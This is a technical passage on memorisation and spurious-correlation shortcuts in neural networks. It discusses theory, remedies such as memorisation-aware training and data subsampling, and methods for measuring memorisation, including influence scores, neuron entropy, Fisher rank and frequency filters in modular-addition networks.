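In their experiment, a classifier without example-specific features first learned the cue. It then had to deal with the exceptions, moved to the core feature and labelled new exceptions correctly. With example-specific features, it stored the exceptions and failed on new ones. The theorem describes a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy and a weight-decay penalty of strength λ on n examples. It assumes that λ → 0, n → ∞, λ√n → ∞ and ρ > 0.501, and has three parts:

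- The classifier fits all its training examples.
- If σ → 0, the probability that it gives a new example its true label y approaches 1.
- If σ stays above zero, d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ√(d/m), where m = ρn is the number of examples that agree with the cue, the probability that it gives a new example the cue's label a approaches 1.

The penalty λ has to vanish because a strong one would prevent the classifier from fitting the exceptions. It must vanish more slowly than 1/√n; the proof uses this to keep the stored noise patterns from adding up to a noticeable effect on new examples. The condition on ρ means the cue agrees with the label at least slightly more often than not. If d is much larger than log n, any two noise patterns are nearly at right angles, so storing one example barely changes the output for another.

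The condition on γ is easier to see from the sum of squared weights. The table uses the rough estimate from the previous section to give this sum for three ways of fitting 10,000 examples with 500 exceptions, γ = 5 and σ = 1. It ignores chance overlaps between noise patterns.

| Noise values per example (d) | Core feature only | Cue, with 500 exceptions stored | Storing all 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
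| 1,000 | 1 | 2.04 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Using the cue requires a squared weight norm of 1/γ² = 0.04, and storing the exceptions adds 4 × 500/d. Storing the m ordinary examples one by one would require about σ⁻²m/d. The condition γ ≫ σ√(d/m) means that using the cue must require a much smaller squared norm than that, since otherwise the classifier could do without any general feature.

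The first row of the table shows a problem with the theorem. With 1,000 noise values, d is far larger than log n, which is about 9, and γ is far larger than σ√(d/m), which is about 0.3. Yet the core feature is still the most efficient solution, because 1,000 noise values are too few to store 500 exceptions efficiently. Overlaps between noise patterns would only make storing them less efficient.

The stated conditions are therefore too weak for the third part. Its proof relies on the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires d to be at least a constant times k log(3n), where k is the number of exceptions. Here k log(3n) is about 5,000. With that stricter condition, the conclusion that a classifier follows the cue if it has ample room to store each exception fits the rest of the evidence.

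### Good, bad and ugly memorisation

Example-specific features are not always harmful. Bayat and colleagues showed this with a task in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The true answer is a smooth function of one core feature, but the training answers contain random errors, and there is no misleading cue. They trained the same kind of model with three strengths of example-specific noise in the input, each time until it fitted the training answers, including their errors, almost perfectly.

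| Standard deviation of the example-specific features | What the model learned | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | The true function, with the errors stored separately | Good |
| 0.001 | Only part of the true function, with much of the rest stored | Bad |
| 0 | A wildly bent curve through every wrong answer | Ugly |

When the example-specific features are weak, using them takes large weights, so training favours fitting as much as possible with the core feature. The model then memorises only the remaining errors, which barely affects its answers on new inputs. When these features are stronger, the model can memorise with smaller weights, and memorisation can replace part of the learning. Without any example-specific features, the model can fit the wrong answers only by distorting the function it learns.

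So removing the means to memorise does not always help. It helped in the classification task, where every label was correct and the core feature could explain all of them, but it produced the worst of the three outcomes when labels were wrong. Memorising examples can also be useful in itself when a dataset contains rare cases.

### Shifting the outputs with held-out predictions

Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorisation-aware training, relies on the fact that a model cannot have memorised an example it has never seen. They first train two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, in a way that encourages both to rely on the cue. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it was not trained on. For a photograph of a camel on grass, for example, that network will probably predict "cow".

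The main network trains on a modified loss. Its logits f(x), the raw outputs that it converts into probabilities, receive a shift before the loss is calculated:

loss = cross-entropy( softmax( f(x) + log p_ho(x) ), y )

Here p_ho(x) is the held-out prediction, adjusted for how often such predictions are correct. If the auxiliary networks use only the background, and the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, p_ho gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for every animal on grass.

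For a cow on grass, the shift then favours the true label by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so the loss on this photograph is low even if the main network outputs nothing useful. For a camel on grass, the shift is 2.9 in the wrong direction, and the network has to overcome it. Because the shift already accounts for what the background predicts, relying on the background again barely reduces the loss, while recognising the animal reduces it on both photographs. At test time, the network runs without the shift.

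The table gives worst-group accuracy when the experimenters used the groups in the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the cue is negation words. In CivilComments, it must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is any mention of demographic groups such as women or Muslims.

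| Dataset | Ordinary training | Memorisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 74.0% |

The gains on the two image datasets are large, and on each they were nearly as large or larger when the validation groups were also unknown. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.3% to 90.4%, mostly because ignoring a cue that is right 95% of the time lowers accuracy on data where the cue still holds. With the modified loss, estimated memorisation scores were also lower and more even across groups.

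The CelebA gain is large partly because the baseline is weak. Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% on the same task with ordinary training, compared with 47.2% here. On Waterbirds, two earlier methods in the same comparison scored slightly over 90%, so this remedy is competitive there but not the best.

It is also less clear why the shift works in long training. Bayat and colleagues argue that upweighting leaves the final solution unchanged and that a shift changes it. Their demonstration uses a shift that grows in proportion to the network's weights, but the shift in the remedy stays fixed. For an example with a large margin m, cross-entropy is close to exp(−m), and a fixed shift δ turns this into

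exp(−(m + δ)) = exp(−δ) × exp(−m)

which is the same as multiplying the example's loss by a constant. A fixed shift should therefore lose its effect eventually, just as upweighting does. That may take very long. In an artificial task with two misleading cues, the remedy was still almost perfect on every group after 12,000 epochs, while ordinary training was no better than chance on the rarest one. On the real datasets, they stopped training early, so part of the gain may come from stopping at the right time.

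### Choosing a tenth of the data

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, June 2026) uses a similar shift to select data instead of to train the final model. Subsampling requires knowing which examples are exceptions, and their method is designed to identify them without group labels.

The method trains two models in turn. After each epoch, the first gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which makes it rely even more on the cue. The second trains with the first model's log-probabilities added to its outputs, which pushes it towards the core feature. Every example then has two scores, its average loss over training under each model. This average is a substitute for the memorisation score, which takes more compute because it compares models trained with and without an example.

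A high score under the first model suggests that an example is an exception. Fazla and Hashemi select these examples first, fill the rest of the quota from the other examples according to their difficulty for the second model, and train an ordinary network on the selected examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four image datasets, including Waterbirds and a version of Colored MNIST.

| Dataset | All the data | Their tenth | Random tenth | Random tenth with equal groups, using group labels |
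|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 92.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 83.4% | 1.8% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 51.1% | 84.0% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, random selection with equal groups did about as well, so balance alone could explain the gain. The quota of one tenth happens to suit Waterbirds very well, because a tenth of the dataset is 480 images and the dataset has 240 exceptions. If selection by the first score includes them all, they will make up half of the selected images, which is close to an ideal balance for removing the cue.

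Colored MNIST and MetaShift are better evidence that the second score helps. In this version of Colored MNIST, the cue strength is 99.5%, and equal random groups gave very unstable results, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points over three runs. As with the shifted loss, the gain on Waterbirds came with a drop in average accuracy, from 98.0% to 92.8%.

### Does a shortcut do harm without memorisation?

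Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations do not always lead to poor generalisation by themselves, and that the harm comes from combining them with memorisation. Their theorem supports this for a linear classifier trained to convergence on data whose core feature predicts every label perfectly. If any of these three conditions fails, a shortcut can do serious harm even if the network memorises nothing.

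If the core feature does not perfectly predict the label, a model that cannot memorise may still benefit from using the cue, as even an ideal learner would on the original Colored MNIST. In a more realistic case, the smallest models of Sagawa and colleagues could not fit their training data, yet without upweighting they did as badly on the worst group as the large ones.

A network can also rely on a simpler cue even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as in the slab experiments of Shah and colleagues. This problem never arises for a linear classifier with a clean, linear core feature.

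The evidence from real networks is mixed. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports how accurately a 50-layer network trained on Waterbirds classified each group.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
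| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Training accuracy on the exceptions was about 12 points higher than test accuracy, which suggests that the network had stored some of them. To find where, You and colleagues zeroed as many as three of its channels (the filters of a convolutional layer), choosing those with the largest gradients or weights. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the exceptions and by at most about 2 on the other groups, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. This fits with a few channels helping to store exceptions. But 12 points is only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The network got more than half of that group wrong even in training, so memorisation cannot account for most of its errors on them.

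Training time matters as well. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a task with only four distinct inputs, one for each combination of label and cue, and no noise. The core feature equals the label, so the classifier with the largest margin ignores the cue completely. Gradient descent approaches that classifier very slowly. Early in training, all examples push about equally hard, and the majority push the cue's weight up. Later steps have to undo this with ever smaller gradients, so the cue's share of the output, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only in proportion to

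1 / ln t

where t is the training time. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units of time merely halves it, and the stronger the cue was in training, the larger it is to begin with. In this tiny task, the classifier gives the right answers as soon as the core feature outweighs the cue. The leftover reliance becomes dangerous if the cue is stronger in the test data than it was in training.

An experiment with two versions of the same image data showed that this effect also occurs in neural networks. In the first version, every image appeared once with the right cue and once with the wrong one. In the second, the copies with the right cue were repeated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new exceptions to memorise and leaves the largest-margin solution unchanged, so memorisation could not explain a difference between the two. Networks trained on the second version still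 relied more on the cue than those trained on the first, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a second effect that longer training does not remove. On real images, a classifier using only the core features needs larger weights as the dataset grows, perhaps because a larger dataset contains more difficult examples. Fitting 500 exceptions with the core features therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting all 10,000 examples. It is cheaper to let the cue help with the majority and give the core features only as much weight as the exceptions need. If r is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for everything, and the cue is +1 or −1, they proved that

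weight on the cue ≥ 1 − 2√r

so r = 0.04 gives a weight of at least 0.6. The argument needs no separate noise features, although with core features as numerous as theirs, fitting the few exceptions may itself involve some memorisation.

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined a method that keeps an ordinarily trained network and retrains only its last layer on a small set of examples with equal groups. The method assumes that the earlier layers already represent the core feature well enough. It can raise worst-group accuracy, but the retrained networks remained susceptible to the spurious cue. Storing exceptions may thus leave a network with a usable representation of the animal and a last layer that still gives too much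 weight to the grass.

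## How to tell the two kinds of memorisation apart in a trained network

How an experimenter tests a trained network for memorisation depends on the data and computing power she has. If she has a labelled test set with a changed cue, she can check whether the network relies on that cue as a shortcut. If she has the training data and enough computing power to retrain, she can measure how far the network memorised each example. If she has only the network and some unlabelled inputs, she has to look for signs of memorisation in its internal activations.

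The changed-cue tests described earlier are the most direct method, but the experimenter has to suspect a particular cue beforehand, then collect or edit images and label them. The tests also cannot show whether the network stored the exceptions in its training data.

### Retraining without an example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation score of example i as

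score(i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i]

Here S is the training set and h(xᵢ) is the trained network's prediction for input xᵢ. Each probability is the share of training runs, with different random starting weights, that give the right label. A score near 1 means the network gets the label right only if it trained on that example. A score near 0 means leaving the example out makes no difference.

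Measuring this score directly takes too many training runs. A standard error of 0.1 requires on the order of 100 runs for each example, or about 5 million for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so every network provides evidence about every example, whether or not it was trained on that example. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Their error bound implies standard errors of at most about 0.035 and 0.05 respectively. This method estimates the score for a training set 70% as large as the original.

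Suppose an experimenter trains 4,000 networks on the cow and camel photographs in this way, and they all rely on the background.

| Photograph | Correct, 2,800 networks that saw it | Correct, 1,200 networks that did not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 2,800 (100%) | 1,188 (99%) | 0.01 |
| Camel on grass | 2,800 (100%) | 120 (10%) | 0.90 |

The cow scores low because of the other cows on grass in the training data. The camel scores high because training on the rest of the data leads the network to the wrong answer for it, so the network gets it right only by memorising it. A shuffled label scores high for the same reason.

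Ideally, the score and the randomised-cue test together separate four kinds of network. The table assumes two classes of equal size.

| How the network fits the data | Accuracy, randomised-cue test | Score, examples that follow the cue | Score, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut only | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, with the exceptions stored | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Every example stored, guessing on new ones | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

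Real networks fall between these rows. A group's average score is roughly its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. For You and colleagues' Waterbirds network, this is 0.12 for landbirds on water and 0.003 for landbirds on land. The exceptions score only moderately higher because the network failed to fit about half of them. A group's score can therefore be low even when the network relies heavily on a shortcut.

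A high score does not prove there is a shortcut, either. In ImageNet, about 32% of the examples scored at least 0.3. Among the high-scoring pictures they inspected, Feldman and Zhang found a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and wrong labels. Some of this memorisation was useful, since removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random selection of the same size. To diagnose a shortcut, the experimenter has to check whether the high-scoring examples share something, such as an unexpected background.

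Becker and colleagues object that the score does not measure memorisation directly. When a network fits its whole training set, the first term is close to 1 for every example, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the network could have classified the example without training on it. They found no correlation between these scores and how well their extra output layer, described earlier, could predict an example's random label. A network may retain many details of an image of a cow on grass, but the image will still score near zero because its label was easy to predict without them.

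### Estimating the score with fewer networks

Feldman and Zhang tried to save computation by training one network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This method detected no memorised examples. The earlier layers had already trained on every example, including those missing from the subset, and they concluded that most of the memorisation happens in those layers.

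Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate the effect of removing an example from its gradient. Near the end of training, they replace the network with a linear approximation, in which each example's gradient acts as its input. They compress these long gradients by random projection, then apply a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a linear classifier. Finally, they average over several networks trained on random subsets and shrink small values to zero. Before those last two steps, the estimated influence of example i on itself is

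φᵢᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where φᵢ is the compressed gradient, Φ is the table of all such gradients, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The first factor is large when few other examples have a similar gradient.

For example, suppose nine cows on grass all have the gradient (1, 0), and one camel on grass has (0, 1). Then ΦᵀΦ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first factor is 1/9 for each cow and 1 for the camel. If p is 0.9 for all ten, the estimates are 0.011 for each cow and 0.1 for the camel. They are estimates of the change in log(p/(1 − p)), so they are not on the same scale as the memorisation score.

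Park and colleagues tested the method by predicting how a network's outputs would change if it were trained on a random half of the data, then training such networks and comparing the results with the predictions. TRAK did about as well as the best earlier method with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), Tong, Zou and colleagues found that the linear approximation and the compression can change the exact ranking of examples, but that very influential examples remain well separated from weakly influential ones. Their main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most networks that can memorise their data.

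TRAK is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to ranking individual examples. Bayat and colleagues used it to compare groups in Waterbirds. After ordinary training, birds on the unexpected background had higher self-influence than birds of the same class on the expected one, as we would expect from the cow and camel example.

Other estimates need only one training run. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, describes counting how often the network labels an example correctly during training. This count had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a score based on the second term of the formula above. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between another proxy from the training process and the subset estimate.

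A measure can correlate strongly with the memorisation score and still miss most of the most memorised images. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) score an image by how well other images of its class surround it in the space of the network's outputs, compared with images of all classes. On CIFAR-100, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.763 with the memorisation score, the strongest of the single-network measures they compared. Yet it found only 88 of the 500 most memorised images, compared with 18 or 19 using the loss or the network's confidence, and 5 expected by chance.

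### Entropy and mutual information of neurons

Bansal and colleagues wanted a test that needs neither retraining nor a labelled test set. They run a trained network on unlabelled inputs similar to its training data and record each neuron's activation, the number it outputs for a given input. Then they measure how much each neuron's activations vary between inputs and how much different neurons duplicate one another.

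For the first, they divide the range of a neuron's activations into equal bins, usually 100. If pⱼ is the share of inputs that fall in bin j, the neuron's entropy in bits is

H(A) = Σ pⱼ log₂(1/pⱼ)

For the second, they use the mutual information between two neurons, which is how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

where H(A, B) is the entropy of the pairs of activations. In practice, they estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring activations, but bins are easier to follow by hand.

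In an example with 16 pictures, 8 are green and 8 are red. Neurons A and B respond only to colour, so each uses one bin for green and another for red. Neurons C and D each spread the pictures evenly over four bins, so that each of the 16 combinations of bins occurs once. The entropy of C, for example, is 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| Neurons | Entropy of each | Entropy of the pair | Mutual information |
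|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit |
| C and D | 2 bits | 4 bits | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 bits |

A and B resemble a network that relies on a shortcut, because one simple cue determines everything its neurons do, while C and D resemble a network that has to tell individual pictures apart. Bansal and colleagues therefore predicted that heuristic memorisation would produce low entropy and high mutual information, and that example-level memorisation would produce high entropy and low mutual information.

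### Six experiments on the neuron measures

Four of their experiments used deliberate damage at five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

In a small plain network trained on *Colored MNIST*, accuracy on digits without the correlation fell as the colour cue grew stronger. Entropy also fell, while mutual information rose. Entropy dropped most sharply when every digit followed the colour rule. The paper defines cue strength as the share of digits that follow this rule. Taken literally, a strength of zero would give every digit the opposite colour, which is also a perfect cue. But accuracy was highest at zero, so the remaining digits probably had random colours.

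The *sentiment adjectives* experiment trained DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, to classify about 6,000 IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Each review contained words such as "great" or "awful", but not words from both the positive and negative lists. The adjective already matched the label in 67% of reviews, and the researchers strengthened the cue by changing the other labels to match. At full strength, a third of the reviews had a label that contradicted their sentiment, so this design mixes a planted cue with wrong labels. Entropy fell in the last two layers but hardly changed in the early ones.

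The other two designs used shuffled labels. On *shuffled MNIST*, entropy rose clearly once a quarter of the labels had been redrawn, and mutual information fell. On *shuffled IMDb*, DistilBERT's entropy rose only at high levels of shuffling, while mutual information fell gradually. Bansal and colleagues suggest that pre-training helped the model keep learning the task despite some wrong labels.

The last two experiments used cues that occur in real data. *Bias-in-Bios* contains about 400,000 biographies, and the task is to predict each person's occupation. Gender is a possible shortcut because some occupations have many more men than women, or the reverse. Bansal and colleagues compared copies of the language model RoBERTa trained on the original biographies, on versions without words that reveal gender, and on versions with men and women balanced within each occupation. The model trained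 on the original data had the lowest entropy, but the others did not rank consistently by entropy. Mutual information was higher when a separate classifier could more easily extract gender from the model.

*NICO++* contains photographs of animals in different settings. In one training set, each of six animals appeared in only one setting, such as bears on grass and dogs in water. In the other, every animal appeared in all of these settings. An 18-layer image network trained on the first set had lower entropy in every part, and higher mutual information, than one trained on the second.

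### How well the measures rank networks

Bansal and colleagues then ranked the networks in each experiment by average entropy and by average mutual information, and compared these rankings with rankings based on labelled data. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. NICO++ is missing because it has only two training sets. The last column is for a ranking by the 2-norm, a simple measure of the size of a network's weights.

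| Experiment | Compared with | Entropy | Mutual information | 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Held-out accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment adjectives | Held-out accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled MNIST | Held-out accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled IMDb | Held-out accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Bias-in-Bios | How easily gender can be extracted | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
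| Bias-in-Bios | Gender gap in recognising occupations | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Bias-in-Bios | Gender gap in the reliability of predictions | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Five levels of damage give ten pairs, so a τ of 0.80 means nine pairs are in the same order and one is reversed. A random ordering of five levels would get a perfect score once in 120 attempts on average. The results on planted damage are therefore encouraging, although the levels are far apart and easy to rank. On Bias-in-Bios, a τ of 0.07 is close to no agreement, with 8 pairs in the same order and 7 reversed.

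The new neuron measures worked well for the two planted shortcuts, where the 2-norm was useless. But the 2-norm ranked the networks with shuffled labels fairly well, and it did better than entropy and mutual information on two of the three Bias-in-Bios comparisons.

The network that generalises better has higher entropy on Colored MNIST but lower entropy on shuffled MNIST, so an experimenter has to know which kind of memorisation to expect or have a reference network that she knows generalises well. Entropy values are comparable only between networks of the same kind and size, because adding layers moved entropy to a different range. Even then, values vary so widely between neurons that Bansal and colleagues warn that a difference of 0.5 in cue strength may be hard to see.

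If a network relies on a shortcut and also stores the exceptions, the shortcut should lower entropy and the stored exceptions should raise it. The two effects could cancel out and make the network look normal. None of the six experiments introduced both kinds of damage at controlled levels to check this.

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with the same neuron measures. The closest later work is by Baygorrea and Gomes, who applied mutual information to a network's predictions instead of its neurons. Their measure is

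I(prediction; given label | true class) / H(given label | true class)

which is 0 if the predictions reveal nothing about the given label beyond the true class, and 1 if they reveal it completely. It rose on the training digits as the network memorised wrong labels, and stayed near zero on held-out digits with newly drawn wrong labels. This supports using mutual information to measure example-level memorisation, but the calculation needs the true labels. They also tried a label-free score based on the entropy of each prediction, which was worse at finding wrongly labelled digits than simpler label-free scores.

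### Fisher rank inflation

A newer internal signal comes from Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*. It requires the training labels and copies of the network saved during training, but no retraining. For each training example, they calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer:

gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) ⊗ zᵢ

As in the linear classifier described earlier, pᵢ − yᵢ is the gap between prediction and given label, here listed for every class. The features that enter the last layer, plus a constant, make up zᵢ. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. After subtracting the average gradient, they find the directions in which the gradients vary and the share qₖ of the total variation along each one. The effective rank is

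exp( Σ qₖ ln(1/qₖ) )

The effective rank is 10 if the gradients vary equally in ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction.

With half the labels wrong, the effective rank rose while the network was memorising and fell once it had fitted the labels. Bathula and Joshi attribute the rise to wrong labels pushing the last layer in varied directions. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the rank peaked at about 29 with clean labels, 63 with 20% wrong and 97 with 60% wrong. Because the rank falls again, measuring it only after training can miss the peak. The rise often began before test accuracy fell, but Bathula and Joshi identified its start after training, using the maximum rank over the whole run.

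They also removed one example's gradient at a time from the calculation to see how much the effective rank changed. At the peak, 95% of the 100 examples that contributed most had wrong labels, compared with about half of all examples. For a vision transformer, the figure was 69%. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors, it was 94%, although only 40% of the labels were wrong.

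The signal is much weaker outside the top 100. On CIFAR-10N, a randomly chosen wrong label contributed more than a randomly chosen correct one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bathula and Joshi acknowledge that the loss or the network's confidence can separate the two groups better in some settings.

Bathula and Joshi also checked whether the method merely finds difficult examples. Correctly labelled images with the highest loss had a slightly negative contribution on average, while wrongly labelled images that the network had already memorised contributed strongly. But the high loss means that the network had not yet fitted those correctly labelled images, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with an unusual, correctly labelled image that the network has memorised. A memorised exception to a shortcut is such an image, and Bathula and Joshi tested memorisation only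 with wrong labels.

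## How to test whether a memorising network still holds the general rule

With 80% of the labels wrong, Baygorrea and Gomes's networks classified up to 86% of new digits correctly early in training, but only 20% at the end. Memorising the wrong labels may have erased the general rule from the weights, or the rule may have survived, with the memorised labels overriding it at the output.

Ketha and Ramaswamy describe the first view as the usual assumption. The developers of a standard method for examining inner layers avoided networks trained on random labels because they expected the measurements to be "entirely meaningless".

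An experimenter can test for the general rule by trying to recover it from the trained network, either by deleting some of the weights or by reading an answer from an inner layer, and then measuring accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy shows that the network held the rule only if the recovery method did not supply it. Some methods could supply it because they use knowledge of what the solution looks like, and others because they can learn the rule from the labels.

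### Modular addition and grokking

The general rule for modular addition is easier to look for in a network's weights than the rule for recognising a cat, because it can be written in one line. Numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, without any information about their order, and picks one of 113 answers.

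High accuracy on new pairs is strong evidence that the network holds the general rule, because copying the answer of a similar training pair does not help. The most similar pairs have one number in common, and their answers always differ.

Networks trained on this task often show *grokking*, which means they generalise suddenly, long after memorising the training data. Training accuracy reaches 100% early, but test accuracy stays low until much later, when it climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers first reported this in 2022, in transformers.

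For a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, mathematicians know an exact solution. Each neuron has a list of weights for the possible values of the first number a, another for the second number b, and a third for the possible answers c. In the solution for P hours, all three lists are waves of the same frequency ω:

cos(2πωa/P + φ₁), cos(2πωb/P + φ₂), cos(2πωc/P + φ₁ + φ₂)

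The neuron adds its first two waves and squares the sum, which produces a wave in a + b. Multiplying by the third wave gives the term

½ cos(2πω(a + b − c)/P)

along with others whose phases vary from neuron to neuron, so that they cancel out in a wide network. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of P and the cosine is 1 at every frequency. With 113 hours there are 56 frequencies, so the cosines add up to 56 for the right answer and to −0.5 for each wrong one.

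Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, used this solution to identify which neurons hold the rule. They trained a network with 500 such neurons on half of all pairs modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without regularisation, it reached nearly 100% on the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also on new pairs. They then scored how closely each neuron's weights resemble a single wave, using the inverse participation ratio

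Σ|ûₖ|⁴ / (Σ|ûₖ|²)²

where ûₖ is the strength of frequency k in the weights. The ratio is 1 if one frequency has all the strength and 1/P if all P components are equally strong.

The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons from the lowest score upwards, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on new pairs. When they started from the highest score, it lost the rule but still reproduced the wrong labels.

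Regularisation changed the balance between the groups of neurons. With strong weight decay, the network first fitted all the training labels and then unlearned the wrong ones. Training accuracy fell to about the share of correct labels, while test accuracy stayed at 100%, and the network gave the true answer for pairs it had seen only with a wrong label. With even stronger weight decay, the weights later shrank towards zero and the network lost the rule as well. Dropout also turned memorising neurons into wave-like ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output.

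These networks were already accurate on new pairs, so the rule was present. With too many wrong labels or too little data, networks fitted the training set but were no better than chance on new pairs. Doshi and colleagues used only the accuracies to classify this outcome as memorisation, and accuracies cannot reveal a rule that does not show in the output.

### Keeping one frequency per neuron

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, published in May 2026, looks for the general rule inside memorising networks. The experimenters trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113 for 200,000 epochs, using half the pairs and giving up to 80% of them wrong labels. At 80%, about 1,280 training pairs had the right answer and 5,110 had a wrong one. Most of the networks used ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones. No exact solution is known for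 ReLU networks, but they also develop wave-like weights when trained on clean data.

The experimenters guessed that each neuron's strongest frequency carries the rule and that its other frequencies store labels. Their frequency filter works as follows:

1. Take one neuron's three lists of weights, each 113 numbers long.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split the list for the answers into waves, and find the strongest frequency.
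3. Keep only that frequency in all three lists.
4. Repeat for every neuron, leave the output biases alone, and test the resulting network without further training.

With 80% of the labels wrong, the original network's output was heavily corrupted, but the filtered network still had near-perfect accuracy on new pairs. They also tested the discarded parts of the weights as a separate network, which still fitted most of the wrong labels and contributed little on new pairs. So in this task, the network had learned the rule, but the memorised labels had hidden it.

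The filter uses no labels, but it does use the knowledge that the solution consists of waves. It is still unlikely to have created the rule, because waves add numbers only if their phases match, with the third equal to the sum of the first two, and the filter does not adjust the phases. In the trained networks the phases matched approximately, though less closely as the share of wrong labels rose. In networks trained on subtraction, the third phase was close to the difference between the first two, as the rule for subtraction requires.

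In a second check, the experimenters replaced the ReLU function after training with squaring or a mirror-image ReLU, without any filtering. Accuracy on new pairs stayed the same or improved, while the network lost some of the wrong labels it had memorised. The rule evidently depends less on the exact shape of the neuron's response than the memorised labels do.

A rougher filter, which kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in a transformer's output layer, raised accuracy on new pairs from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the memorised fraction from 100% to 36.8%. This improvement was much smaller than in the simpler networks.

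Test error also depended on network size, following a pattern called *double descent*. It rose near the size at which a network can just fit every training label, then fell again in larger networks. The experimenters suggest that the rule and the wrong labels compete for capacity until the network is large enough to hold both. Stronger weight decay shifted the peak to larger networks. Stephenson and colleagues also found double descent when they widened an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels shuffled. Neither result contradicts Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models can do worse on exceptions to a shortcut, since that finding concerns misleading cues rather than wrong labels.

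Most tasks have no known solution to build a filter from. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* therefore includes a method that selects whole neurons by their strength,

max|w| × φ(max|u| + max|v|)

where u, v and w are the neuron's three lists of weights and φ is its response function. This is roughly the largest contribution the neuron could make to any answer. The experimenters ranked the neurons by strength and kept as many of the strongest as gave the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation pairs.

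Keeping only the selected neurons raised test accuracy, mainly when few labels were wrong, but by much less than the frequency filter did. Applying the filter to the selected neurons helped further, but still much less than filtering the whole network. The discarded neurons must therefore have held part of the rule, so the division between neurons was less neat than the one Doshi and colleagues found. They had mostly used squaring neurons and a different loss, so the heavier label noise may not be the only reason for the difference.

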